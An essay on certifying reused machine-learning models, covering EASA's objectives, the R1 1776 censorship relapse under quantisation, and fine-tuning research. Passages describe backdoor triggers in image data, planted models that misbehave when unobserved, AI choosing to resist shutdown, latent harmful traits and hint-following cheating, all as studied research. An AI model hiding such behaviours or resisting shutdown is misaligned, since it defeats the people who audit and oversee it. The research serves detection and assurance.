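- **RU-01:** Before using a trained model, the applicant must assess the impact of reusing it. The assessment covers whether the intended behaviour, ODD and performance suit the new use, whether the technical documentation is adequate, any licensing or legal restrictions, and the development level the new use requires.
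- **RU-02:** The applicant must analyse the model's functions to confirm that they suit the requirements and architecture of the new system.
- **RU-03:** The applicant must analyse the functions it will not use and prepare to deactivate them.

EASA wrote RU-02 and RU-03 for off-the-shelf models, which may be commercial or open-source. It also applies them to the base model in transfer learning, its term for adapting a trained model to a new, often related task. Most of the other objectives apply too, but to different extents:

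| Objectives | Off-the-shelf model | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data management (DM-01 to DM-07) | Test data only; DM-06, on splitting the data, does not apply | All apply, with a possible exemption from DM-05 on designing input features |
| Training requirements (LM-02) | Does not apply | Applies |
| Training environment, bounds, training records, optimisation, reproducibility and stability of learning (LM-03 to LM-08, LM-11) | The model's documentation can earn credit; the objectives apply if it is insufficient | All apply |
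| Tests and description of the trained model (LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-15) | Apply, unless the supplier delivers an inference model already verified on a target platform | All apply |
| Conversion to the inference model (IMP-01 to IMP-05) | Apply, with the same exception | All apply |
| Verification of the inference model (IMP-06 to IMP-11) | Apply | All apply |

Good documentation can therefore save the user of an off-the-shelf model a lot of work. Without it, the user must meet additional objectives and may have no way of doing so. LM-05 calls for the training curves, which show how the errors fell during training. LM-07 calls for evidence that the training is reproducible, and LM-11 for an analysis of how the result changes with different training data or random starting weights. A company that has only the finished weights can't supply any of these.

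EASA leaves unclear whether its data objectives for a fine-tuned model cover the data used to train the base model. The objectives apply in full, and the means of compliance for DM-07 include unambiguous traceability from the data sets to their sources, with every processing step reproducible. But the transfer learning section describes data management as delivering the data sets for the rest of the process, which suggests that only the new data count. If the objectives also cover the base model's data, few public models could qualify. If they don't, an applicant can have perfect records of its own data and almost no records of the data that shaped most of the weights. The wording fits the more lenient reading better, though EASA does ask for specific attention to the base model's documentation, version and quality assurance.

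The Concept Paper also covers models that an authority has already approved. It considers four changes: a new installation, such as another airport; a new function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft; a new development environment; and a new onboard computer. These resemble the cases in section 12.1 of DO-178C. For a new onboard computer, the applicant can keep credit for nearly all the training objectives and focus on the inference model. For the other three changes, the applicant has to revisit most of the training and verification objectives. This guidance is hard to reconcile with a preliminary note that modifying previously developed models "is not warranted".

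If an approved model needs a higher development level, EASA allows reverse engineering to fill gaps in the model's records, but doesn't explain how to do this for a neural network. Verocel could recover requirements from the Ada library because its engineers could read the code and consult the language manual. An engineer can run a network and describe its outputs, but can't determine from them what the original training data were.

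### A runway detector built on a public image model

Now suppose the company builds its runway detector from a public model that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, such as dogs and teapots, and was trained on 1.2 million photographs from the web. The company replaces the output layer with one that gives the positions of the runway's four corners. It freezes the early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges, and trains the rest on its 60,000 approach pictures, except those it sets aside for validation and testing. It then quantises the model to fit the onboard computer. The safety assessment puts the display at Level C.

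| Record | The company's own pictures and training | The public model | What EASA's guidance asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the pictures | Airport, flight, camera and time for each | A general description of the web sources | Traceability to source data (DM-07) |
| Labels | Written instructions and corrections | Category names, but no record of errors | Labels that meet the quality requirements (DM-02) |
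| Processing | Programs the company can run again | A partial description | Documented, reproducible steps (DM-04, DM-07) |
| Training | Settings, curves and repeated runs | Final weights and some settings | Training results and evidence of reproducibility (LM-05, LM-07) |
| Intended conditions | A defined ODD | None for flight | An assessment of whether the ODDs are compatible (RU-01) |
| Version | Every version under control | An exact copy of the downloaded weights | Version control, with attention to the base model (CM-01) |

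The company can't fill the gaps in the third column by taking more care with its own work. EASA's one concession for data from outside sources is to let an applicant treat a later stage in the data's history as the origin, if the applicant explains how the source managed the data up to that stage. The company has no record of how the web photographs were managed, and EASA doesn't offer to treat downloaded weights as the origin.

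Tests can make up for some of this. If most of the web photographs were taken in daylight, the frozen layers may respond poorly to faint edges at night. Testing on enough night pictures from the reserved airports would reveal that weakness, even if nobody had seen the web photographs. Tests are much less likely to expose a backdoor, a planted response to a rare trigger. Suppose somebody altered some of the web photographs so that a small yellow square disrupts the network's recognition of edges. If that response survives fine-tuning, the detector could pass every test that doesn't contain the square.

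RU-03 is even harder to satisfy. Removing the old output layer stops the system from reporting a dog, which is similar to deactivating a function in ordinary software. But every runway picture still passes through the remaining layers, which contain features that helped tell dogs apart. The company can't simply switch those features off, because the detector may use the same ones to find runways. EASA doesn't say whether removing the output layer would be enough.

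### Where the rules stand

EASA has moved from concept papers to formal rulemaking, but has not finished. It published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to its paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to the rules for each aviation domain. EASA's September paper didn't list that second proposal among its publications, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the domain work as still under way.

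The Concept Paper is also due for replacement. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* page still lists Issue 3 as proposed.

EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are writing a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. If regulators accept it, applicants could use it much as they use DO-178C for software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presentation reported that a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation on 1 August 2025. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but as of late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A report of supporting information and another on use cases are due in mid-2027.

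Bezzecchi and colleagues report a more basic concern from the FAA, which considers the draft standard too focused on the development process and not focused enough on the model that will fly. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as precision, expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, then prove that the deployed system meets them. That approach would suit an inherited model better, since a company can measure these properties without knowing the model's full history. But the FAA also wants the applicant's data to cover the domain of valid inputs, and tests alone can't establish the very low failure rates required at the highest levels.

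In the meantime, the FAA handles applications case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA research report published in June, recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor can take over from a model that leaves its safe limits. The research ended in September 2024, and its recommendations are not FAA policy.

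### Which models are in scope

Issue 2 of the Concept Paper covers supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, and unsupervised learning, which EASA initially limits to Level D. The paper excludes models that keep learning in operation. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting no machine learning components at Levels A or B. The draft of ED-324 covers only supervised models that stay fixed in operation, up to Level C. The Level C runway detector falls within the scope of both documents.

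Although large language models are deep neural networks, EASA classes them as hybrid AI and left them for later issues of the Concept Paper. NPA 2025-07 also leaves generative AI for later. Proposed Issue 3 would cover language models and allow off-the-shelf ones under strict limits on criticality, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters. If EASA keeps RU-03, it will be harder to meet with a language model than with the runway detector. An airline that fine-tunes a language model to summarise weather reports can't remove the unused functions by deleting the output layer, because the same layer produces the summaries and everything else the model can write.

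## R1 1776: removed censorship that returned when the model was compressed

A developer can try to train an unwanted function out of a language model, but can't delete it by removing a layer. In February 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity took DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that wouldn't discuss many political subjects, and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. Perplexity's tests showed that the censorship had almost disappeared, but researchers later found it again in a compressed copy of the model.

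### What Perplexity set out to remove

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, and anyone can download its weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, excluding any that one of three American models treated as harmful. R1 skipped its reasoning on all 10,030. It answered 97% with stock statements favourable to the Chinese government and refused to answer the rest. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects.

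Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes Perplexity's account of its method. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity used the list to build a multilingual classifier, then ran it over questions from users who had agreed to let the company train on them, which produced 40,000 prompts. The company found it difficult to get good answers to these prompts, and The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that it didn't disclose exactly where the answers came from.

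Perplexity announced the result, R1 1776, on 18 February. The full version has 671 billion weights, and a smaller one has about 70 billion. To test for censorship, Perplexity used more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and human annotators and language models judged whether each answer was evasive or overly sanitised. The smaller version's "China Censorship" score fell from 80.53 before the fine-tuning to 0.2 after it, according to Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*. If these are percentages, about two answers in a thousand still failed. The model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

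### Refusals at 8 bits

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for topics that the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 refused to discuss. The model refused none of the politically sensitive topics at 16 bits per weight, the precision at which Perplexity published it. After quantisation to 8 bits, it refused ten clusters of these topics, including Taiwan, human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic and the Chinese political system.

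When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy of the model reasoned about the question and then described the protests. Given the same question, the 8-bit copy produced no reasoning and replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."

A count of clusters doesn't show how often the 8-bit model refused. Rager and colleagues counted a topic as refused if the model refused at least half of a handful of requests about it, so a rise from 40% to 60% would have been enough to change a topic's classification. But Perplexity's score of 0.2 suggests that the 16-bit model was well below that threshold.

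Companies routinely quantise models to 8 bits to reduce running costs. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company's production API, through which customers' programs reach the model, also ran a quantised version. That version censored its answers substantially more than the one Perplexity had evaluated during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, but Rager and colleagues don't say how, or which size of model the API was running.

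### Which developer's training the refusals came from

The audited model passed through three companies. Meta made Llama 3.3, and DeepSeek fine-tuned it on answers generated by R1, a process called distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples for its family of distilled models. Perplexity then fine-tuned DeepSeek's version. This history takes some care to establish because Perplexity describes the model on its page as a distillation of R1 1776 onto Llama, while the page's metadata lists DeepSeek's distillation as the base model.

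Testing each ancestor in turn shows where the refusals entered:

| Model | Politically sensitive topics in the search by Rager and colleagues | Perplexity's censorship score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta | Answered | Not reported |
| DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Llama | Refused | 80.53 |
| Perplexity's version at 16 bits | Answered | 0.2 |
| Perplexity's version at 8 bits | Ten clusters refused | Not reported |

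Llama answered these questions, so the refusals came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning rather than from anything Meta did. The wording supports this, since the 8-bit model's reply opens with the same sentence as R1's standard refusal. The audited model contains none of R1's weights, so it must have learned that sentence from R1's answers.

A few censored answers among the training samples could have been enough to teach the model to censor. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion weights on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. It then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores held up. The experiment doesn't show how many censored answers DeepSeek's data would have needed, because 30 would be a much smaller share of its 800,000 samples.

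One measurement conflicts with this history. Naseh and colleagues also put their 10,030 questions to DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight distillation and found censorship in only 0.15% of the answers. Perplexity scored the same model at 80.53, and Rager and colleagues found that it refused whole topics. Definitions explain some of the gap, since Perplexity also counted sanitised answers, but not all of it, because Rager and colleagues counted refusals, as Naseh and colleagues did. The teams also asked different questions and perhaps formatted them differently for the model. The direction of the inheritance still seems secure, given the identical refusal, but it is uncertain how strongly DeepSeek's distillation was disposed to censor.

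### What rounding does to a small change

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, called the result surprising in a forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*. He guessed, without testing it, that Perplexity's fine-tuning had taught the model to answer by a mechanism so brittle that the numerical errors from quantisation broke it. Another conjecture in the same discussion, also offered without a test, was that the fine-tuning had changed the weights by less than the quantisation step, so rounding undid the changes.

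The second conjecture is easy to check on paper. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.5. A common 8-bit scheme has 127 steps on each side of zero, so each step is

0.5 / 127 ≈ 0.0039

Now suppose that fine-tuning raises every weight in the group by 0.001. A weight that goes from 0.099 to 0.100 rounds to 25 steps, or 0.0984, both before and after, and the change is lost. A weight that goes from 0.100 to 0.101 moves from 25 steps to 26, so its rounded value rises by a full 0.0039. A weight changes its rounded value only if it starts within 0.001 of the next rounding boundary. If the weights are evenly spread, the share that do is

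0.001 / 0.0039 ≈ 25%

Rounding therefore removes the change in about three quarters of the weights. In the remaining quarter, it makes the change almost four times as large, at 0.0039, so the average change across all the weights is still about 0.001. At 4 bits, with seven steps on each side of zero, the step is 0.071. Only 1.4% of the weights then change their rounded value, but each moves by 71 times as much as fine-tuning moved it, so the average is again about 0.001.

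In this example, rounding replaces the fine-tuning's small, even adjustment with an uneven one that has the same average, so it doesn't undo the fine-tuning. The typical rounding error at 8 bits is about 0.0011 per weight, slightly more than the fine-tuning adjustment itself. Most of these errors cancel out when the network adds up thousands of terms, but they may still disrupt a mechanism that depends on a fine balance between particular weights. This fits Marks's guess better than the idea that rounding simply erases the fine-tuning.

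The outcome also depends on the size of the largest weight in each group, because that weight sets the rounding step. If the largest weight is 0.1, the 8-bit step is 0.0008, so a change of 0.001 alters every rounded value.

Erasure is much more plausible if the original weights already sit on the rounding grid, because any change smaller than half a step, here 0.002, then rounds back to the original value. Rounding would remove a change of 0.001 from every weight, instead of from three quarters of them, and there would be no oversized jumps to compensate. This is why the forum discussion also pointed out that DeepSeek trained R1 in an 8-bit format called FP8, so quantising R1 1776 might partly restore the original. The point may apply to the full version, but it doesn't obviously apply to the model that Rager and colleagues audited, which descends from Llama and inherited none of R1's weights.

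Their results also suggest that compression didn't fully restore the behavior of DeepSeek's model. The 8-bit version of R1 1776 answered questions about protests and subversive content, which DeepSeek's distilled model refused. It also answered questions on some subjects unrelated to China, such as academic dishonesty, that DeepSeek's model refused but Llama didn't.

### Evidence from unlearning

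Some months before R1 1776 appeared, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that quantisation could bring back something a developer had trained away. Their paper, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested several unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget particular material, such as copyrighted books, while keeping its other abilities. Models treated with methods that also tried to protect their usefulness kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits.

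As a control, Zhang and colleagues quantised to 4 bits a model that had never been trained on the targeted material, and it reproduced little or none of it. Rounding a model's weights can't create knowledge of a news article, so the unlearned models must still have contained it. By the same reasoning, R1 1776 probably still contained DeepSeek's refusals when it passed Perplexity's tests.

They explained this with the erasure argument. Unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible to avoid damaging the model, so the old and new weights tend to round to the same values. They wrote that a change has to exceed the step size to register, but a smaller change is enough when the weight is close to a rounding boundary.

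At 8 bits, however, the unlearned models behaved much as they did at full precision. With one method, unlearning cut the score for reciting Harry Potter text from 99.8 to 13.0. The score was 12.4 after quantisation to 8 bits and 75.6 after quantisation to 4 bits. These results make R1 1776's relapse at 8 bits more puzzling.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, gave an account closer to Marks's. They described the model's possible weights as a landscape whose height is the error on the training goal. Unlearning tends to stop in a narrow pit, where a small step in almost any direction raises the error sharply. The model's general abilities lie in a broad valley, so the same step hardly affects them. This would explain how a quantised model can lose its latest training while its benchmark scores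 barely change.

Wang and colleagues then simulated rounding errors on the most sensitive weights during unlearning, to push the model towards a flatter region of the loss landscape. In one test on the news articles, this reduced the knowledge score after 4-bit quantisation from 50.1 to 28.3, close to its full-precision level. Word-for-word recall after quantisation fell only from 25.0 to 21.1, though it had been zero at full precision. The partial success doesn't settle which explanation is right, because training with simulated rounding would also encourage weight changes large enough to survive rounding.

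### Later tests at 8 and 4 bits

The closest later test at 8 bits involved DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family as R1 that DeepSeek also released in FP8. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) converted it to 16 bits, fine-tuned it to converse in a distinctive style, and rounded it back to FP8. On a style scale from 0 to 2, the original model scored 0.215 and the fine-tuned one 1.709. Standard rounding reduced that to 1.081, losing about 42% of what the fine-tuning had added, but general ability did not fall.

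Yu and colleagues also varied the rounding without changing the fine-tuned weights. When they chose the rounding scale to minimise the overall rounding error, the style score fell as low as 0.260, nearly back to its value before fine-tuning. When they chose the scale to preserve the direction in which fine-tuning had moved each weight, the score recovered to 1.718. This is good evidence that 8-bit rounding can undo fine-tuning in a model whose weights started out in an 8-bit format. It makes the FP8 conjecture more credible for the full R1 1776, though the style data were a toy example and the fine-tuning was not meant to suppress an older behaviour.

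Masud and Shefa's *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) is the better comparison for a model that started out at 16 bits. They gave a model with 7 billion weights a hidden preference for pandas by training it on number sequences written by a copy of the model that already had the preference. At 16 bits, it named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, against 17% for control models. Quantisation to 8 bits made little difference. At 4 bits, one common method raised the figure to about 64% and another lowered it to about 29%, although their rounding errors were almost the same size.

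Both methods preserved over 99% of the fine-tuning's change to the weights, measured along its original direction, as the averages in the rounding example suggest. Masud and Shefa then kept one method's rounding errors but shuffled them among neighbouring weights. Depending on the shuffle, the preference ranged from about 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength. The pattern of the errors therefore affected the preference, and erasure of the fine-tuning did not explain the changes.

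This favours brittleness, but it doesn't explain R1 1776 either. Masud and Shefa found that a preference taught openly, through text about pandas, was much more stable than one taught through numbers, and Perplexity also taught its model openly. They couldn't tell whether the difference came from the kind of training or from how much it had changed the weights. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, likewise found no net change in refusals in 8-bit versions of three small chat models. The effects at 4 bits depended on the specific rounding errors.

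R1 1776 therefore looks like an unusual case, and the explanation for it is still a conjecture. Anyone with enough computer memory could test it further, because the weights of both DeepSeek's distillation and Perplexity's version are public. Subtracting DeepSeek's weights from Perplexity's would show how large the changes were, and rounding both sets would show how many of the changes disappear. If few did, the next step would be to shuffle the rounding errors and see whether the refusals appeared after some shuffles and not others.

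### The model tested and the model served

Whatever the mechanism, the practical lesson is that evidence about one version of a model may not hold for another. Perplexity had evidence about the 16-bit model but served its customers a compressed version. Testing the 16-bit model on more than 1,000 examples wouldn't have revealed the problem, because that model did answer the questions. The engineers who simulated Ariane 5's flight made a similar substitution when they used software models in place of the real guidance units.

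General benchmarks wouldn't have exposed the problem. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) compared quality scores with safety scores across 51 combinations of model and quantisation level. All 36 pairs of measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. A team that saw its quantised model still solve mathematics problems would have learned very little about whether it still answered questions on Taiwan.

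Under EASA's proposed objective IMP-08, applicants would measure performance again on the converted model, which would probably have caught the fault. Perplexity already had the questions and the judges, so it only needed to run them again on the version in production. Naseh and colleagues later reported getting no refusals when they put all 10,030 of their questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API. Their paper came out in May 2025 but doesn't give the date of the test. If they ran it after 8 April, the result is good evidence that the fix worked.

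Perplexity can fix its own service but not other people's copies. The Hugging Face page for the smaller model lists 18 quantised versions, and Perplexity's score of 0.2 does not apply to any of them. Testing one 4-bit copy would not show how another behaves, since two 4-bit methods shifted Masud and Shefa's panda results in opposite directions. Red Hat avoids the equivalent problem by making customers use its own signed packages, but a developer that publishes weights for anyone to convert does not have that control.

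Perplexity also knew what to look for, since the product's purpose was to remove the censorship. A company that fine-tuned the same DeepSeek model to teach algebra would have had no reason to test it with questions about Tiananmen Square. It could test the exact 8-bit file it meant to ship and still not find out how the tutor would answer a student who asked about the subject.

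## Experiments on what fine-tuning leaves behind

The company with the algebra tutor doesn't know which behaviours to look for, and it has none of DeepSeek's training data. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting a behaviour themselves or by using models whose training they controlled from the start. They can then fine-tune a model and check separately whether the behaviour still appears in its answers and whether the mechanism that produced it is still in the weights.

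### Rules a model stops using but still understands

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language. Each sequence starts from a single symbol. The grammar expands it into a pair of symbols, expands each of those into another pair, and so on through four levels, ending with 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, much as a greeting might be "good morning" or "hello there". The researchers trained a network with 12.6 million weights until it used all six, then fine-tuned it on sequences that contained only three of them, without explicitly penalising the other three.

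The model's output changed first. At the start, about half the expansions it produced were ones that the fine-tuning data left out, but that share soon fell to nearly zero. To test whether the model still understood these deleted expansions, Luo and colleagues replaced a kept expansion in a sequence with a deleted one that had the same meaning. The network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, hardly changed. The model could also still predict what came next in text full of deleted expansions. These abilities began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training than it had taken to change the output.

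Luo and colleagues explain the gap by separating two kinds of movement in the weights. Every batch of fine-tuning examples favours the kept expansions, which pushes some weights steadily in one direction. The random choice of examples in each batch adds noise. With their training algorithm, one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. After t steps a steady push has moved it by ηt, while random steps mostly cancel out and move it by only about η√t. The time needed to move a distance D is therefore:

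- steady push: t = D/η
- random drift: t = (D/η)²

If the push changes the output and the drift destroys the understanding, then with a learning rate three times lower, the output should take three times as long to change and the understanding nine times as long to disappear. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates, and the results fitted this prediction. A developer who fine-tunes with a low learning rate to protect a model's general abilities may therefore also preserve what they wanted to remove. When Luo and colleagues added a strong enough pull towards the original weights, the output changed just as fast, but the model kept its understanding of the deleted expansions for the whole run.

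They also retrained the fine-tuned model on the full grammar. When they started before its understanding had faded, it relearned the deleted expansions at the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them. Most of this advantage disappeared later on. This test used a single random seed. Unlike retraining, prompting the model with text that contained deleted expansions did not lead it to start producing them.

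A second experiment used real languages. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million weights on passages that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French got worse only after that. When they retrained the step-100 model on mixed text, it recovered its French almost immediately. Models from step 1,000 onwards needed almost as much retraining as a control model that had never seen French. Fine-tuning can therefore remove an ability thoroughly, and here it did so in about 1% as many steps as pretraining took.

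The dental booking firm's 5,000 conversations, at perhaps 500 tokens each, come to 2.5 million tokens, fewer than the 3.3 million in the first 100 steps of this experiment. The comparison is loose, because a commercial model is hundreds of times larger and firms often train on their data several times, but it suggests that a small fine-tuning job may well stop at the stage where only the output has changed.

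The findings apply only to fine-tuning that narrows the range of a model's inputs. When Luo and colleagues gave the model new rules instead, it forgot and relearned in a different pattern. They also fine-tuned two code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use a single formatting style, and found the same gap only in some cases.

### A circuit shared by two relatives

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) provides evidence from a larger model. It compares Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model specialised for computer security, with Meta's general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both had to classify scripts in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, as malicious or harmless. Fetterman used 293 pairs of scripts. The harmful and harmless scripts in each pair contained the same suspicious-looking commands, so a model couldn't succeed by spotting a command.

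Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier in the text. To find the ones that mattered, Fetterman interfered with small groups of them and measured how the verdict changed. In the security model, interfering with a route from one head in the first layer to three heads in layer 12 removed about 77% of the average margin in favour of "malicious". It reversed the verdict on only 87 of the 293 pairs, so other parts of the network contribute too.

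Llama relied on the same head in the first layer and on the same later layer as the security model. The specialised training had changed which heads in layer 12 mattered most and made the model depend on fewer of them. On a smaller set of 74 pairs, the security model scored 100% and Llama 95.3%. Fetterman concludes that the training sharpened an existing circuit rather than building a new detector.

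Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the security model were both built from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1, and neither was built from the other, so the circuit they share probably dates from pretraining. The study covers only two models and one task, which is too little to show how common this is, and it has no control with the same architecture but a different pretraining run.

### Detecting a hidden behaviour by how easily it returns

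If a model keeps the machinery for a behaviour, a little training should be enough to bring the behaviour out. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this idea into a test. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow the training to change only a randomly chosen fraction p of the trainable weights. Then they compare the result with unrestricted training:

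R = behaviour score with fraction p / behaviour score with all trainable weights

A model that already tends towards the behaviour only has to change when it shows it. A model without the tendency has more to learn, which may be impossible with too few adjustable weights. The fraction of adjustable weights has to be right, because neither model learns anything if it is too small and both learn the behaviour easily if it is too large.

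Kane and colleagues first tried this on models whose hidden behaviour they already knew. They trained five copies of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One copy, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Five control models behaved well under the same prompts. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart using ten kinds of prompting attack. When they trained the models with 5% of the weights trainable, each misbehaving model learned its own misbehaviour more readily than its control did.

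Kane and colleagues then tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma3-27b-it sometimes writes as if in emotional distress, but only after several turns of conversation. They fine-tuned it on 450 single distressed replies. Updating 5% of the weights in an adapter produced about as much distress as updating all of them. In an adapter with 131,072 weights for one layer, 5% is about 6,550 weights. Two control behaviours, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, required updating at least 25% of the weights.

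The result for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was clearer. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

Comparing behaviours within one model has a weakness, because some behaviours are harder to learn than others. Greek may need more adjustable weights than distress in any model. In the planted-behaviour experiments, every model struggled to learn to leave a list of tasks half finished, including the one that already had the habit. Better evidence comes from comparing Gemma with two models of similar size that don't show the distress, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Gemma could reach its full level of distress with 25% or less of the adapter, but neither of the other models could reach its own.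 Gemma needed 15–25% in this comparison, however, so the 5% figure is not a firm threshold.

The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour or have examples that match it exactly. In seven models from an outside test suite, training on related behaviour was enough. The auditor must still suspect the right kind of behaviour, because each run tests one candidate. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the test gives false alarms or misses a behaviour.

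### Traits that predate the fine-tuning

Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that planted behaviours can survive safety training. Later experiments have looked at traits that a model picks up from ordinary-looking documents earlier in its training.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems behaving well in one version and badly in the other. Each model then answered questions in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions, such as accepting or resisting a shutdown.

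On the main set of questions, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the model given documents about bad behaviour 51%, and the model given documents about good behaviour 9%. Tice and colleagues then gave all four the same further training, first on more than two million sample conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given documents about good behaviour.

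A difference in the base model had therefore survived extensive fine-tuning. But the model trained with the documents about bad behaviour, which started out worst, behaved better after fine-tuning than the ordinary one. Ranking the base models by their behaviour would therefore have given the wrong ranking of their derivatives. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

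The questions were simple two-way choices, and the safety examples in the further training dealt mostly with other risks, such as toxic or dangerous requests. Training on more relevant examples might have closed the gap. The cost of pretraining also ruled out repeating each run to see how much the results vary by chance.

Tice and colleagues could see these traits before fine-tuning, but in Hahm, Jin and colleagues' *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), the trait appeared only after the model was fine-tuned for something else. The researchers wrote 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated traits and mixed them with general web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. Another is fascinated by quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity.

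After training on the documents, the models showed the second habit in 0% of their answers. Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 1,000 harmless questions and answers that displayed only the first habit, such as explanations of science in the duck's style. The second habit then appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to relevant questions, depending on the character and the model. The same fine-tuning had no such effect on models that had not been trained on the documents.

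The result depended heavily on the fine-tuning data. When Hahm and colleagues taught one of the models a similar habit that the documents didn't mention, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the second habit appeared in at most 10% of answers. A base model could therefore pass its developer's tests, and those of several companies that fine-tune it, and still misbehave when another company fine-tunes it.

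The links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a new character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning a model only to explain science like a duck then led it to recommend whisky in 64% of relevant answers, although no document mentioned ducks and whisky together. Someone could read every training document and not notice the problem.

The documents were highly concentrated and came shortly before the fine-tuning. In a commercial model's training data, a few documents about a character would be scattered among billions of others, and the experiment doesn't show whether such links would form under those conditions. Each percentage also comes from only ten questions, asked ten times.

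### Where unwanted behaviour comes back

Later harmless fine-tuning is the best-documented setting, and *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example, using deliberately suppressed behaviour. The researchers trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and measured how often the hint changed an answer that the model otherwise got right. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the rate was 70.3% after this training and 5.9% after 1,000 corrective examples. Training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems then raised it to 11.1%.

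That relapse is modest, about five more changed answers on a 200-question test, and the original model had followed the hints 26.1% of the time before any training to cheat. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the rate rose only from 3.9% to 4.5%, which could be chance.

Part of a relapse may also be unrelated to the suppressed behaviour. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which researchers trained models not to follow misleading cues, then fine-tuned them for 125 steps on harmless instructions. Cue following rose in every treated model, but also in the original, untreated one. After the researchers subtracted that general increase, the relapse in the Gemma models was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. Part of the rise in the hint experiment could have the same cause.

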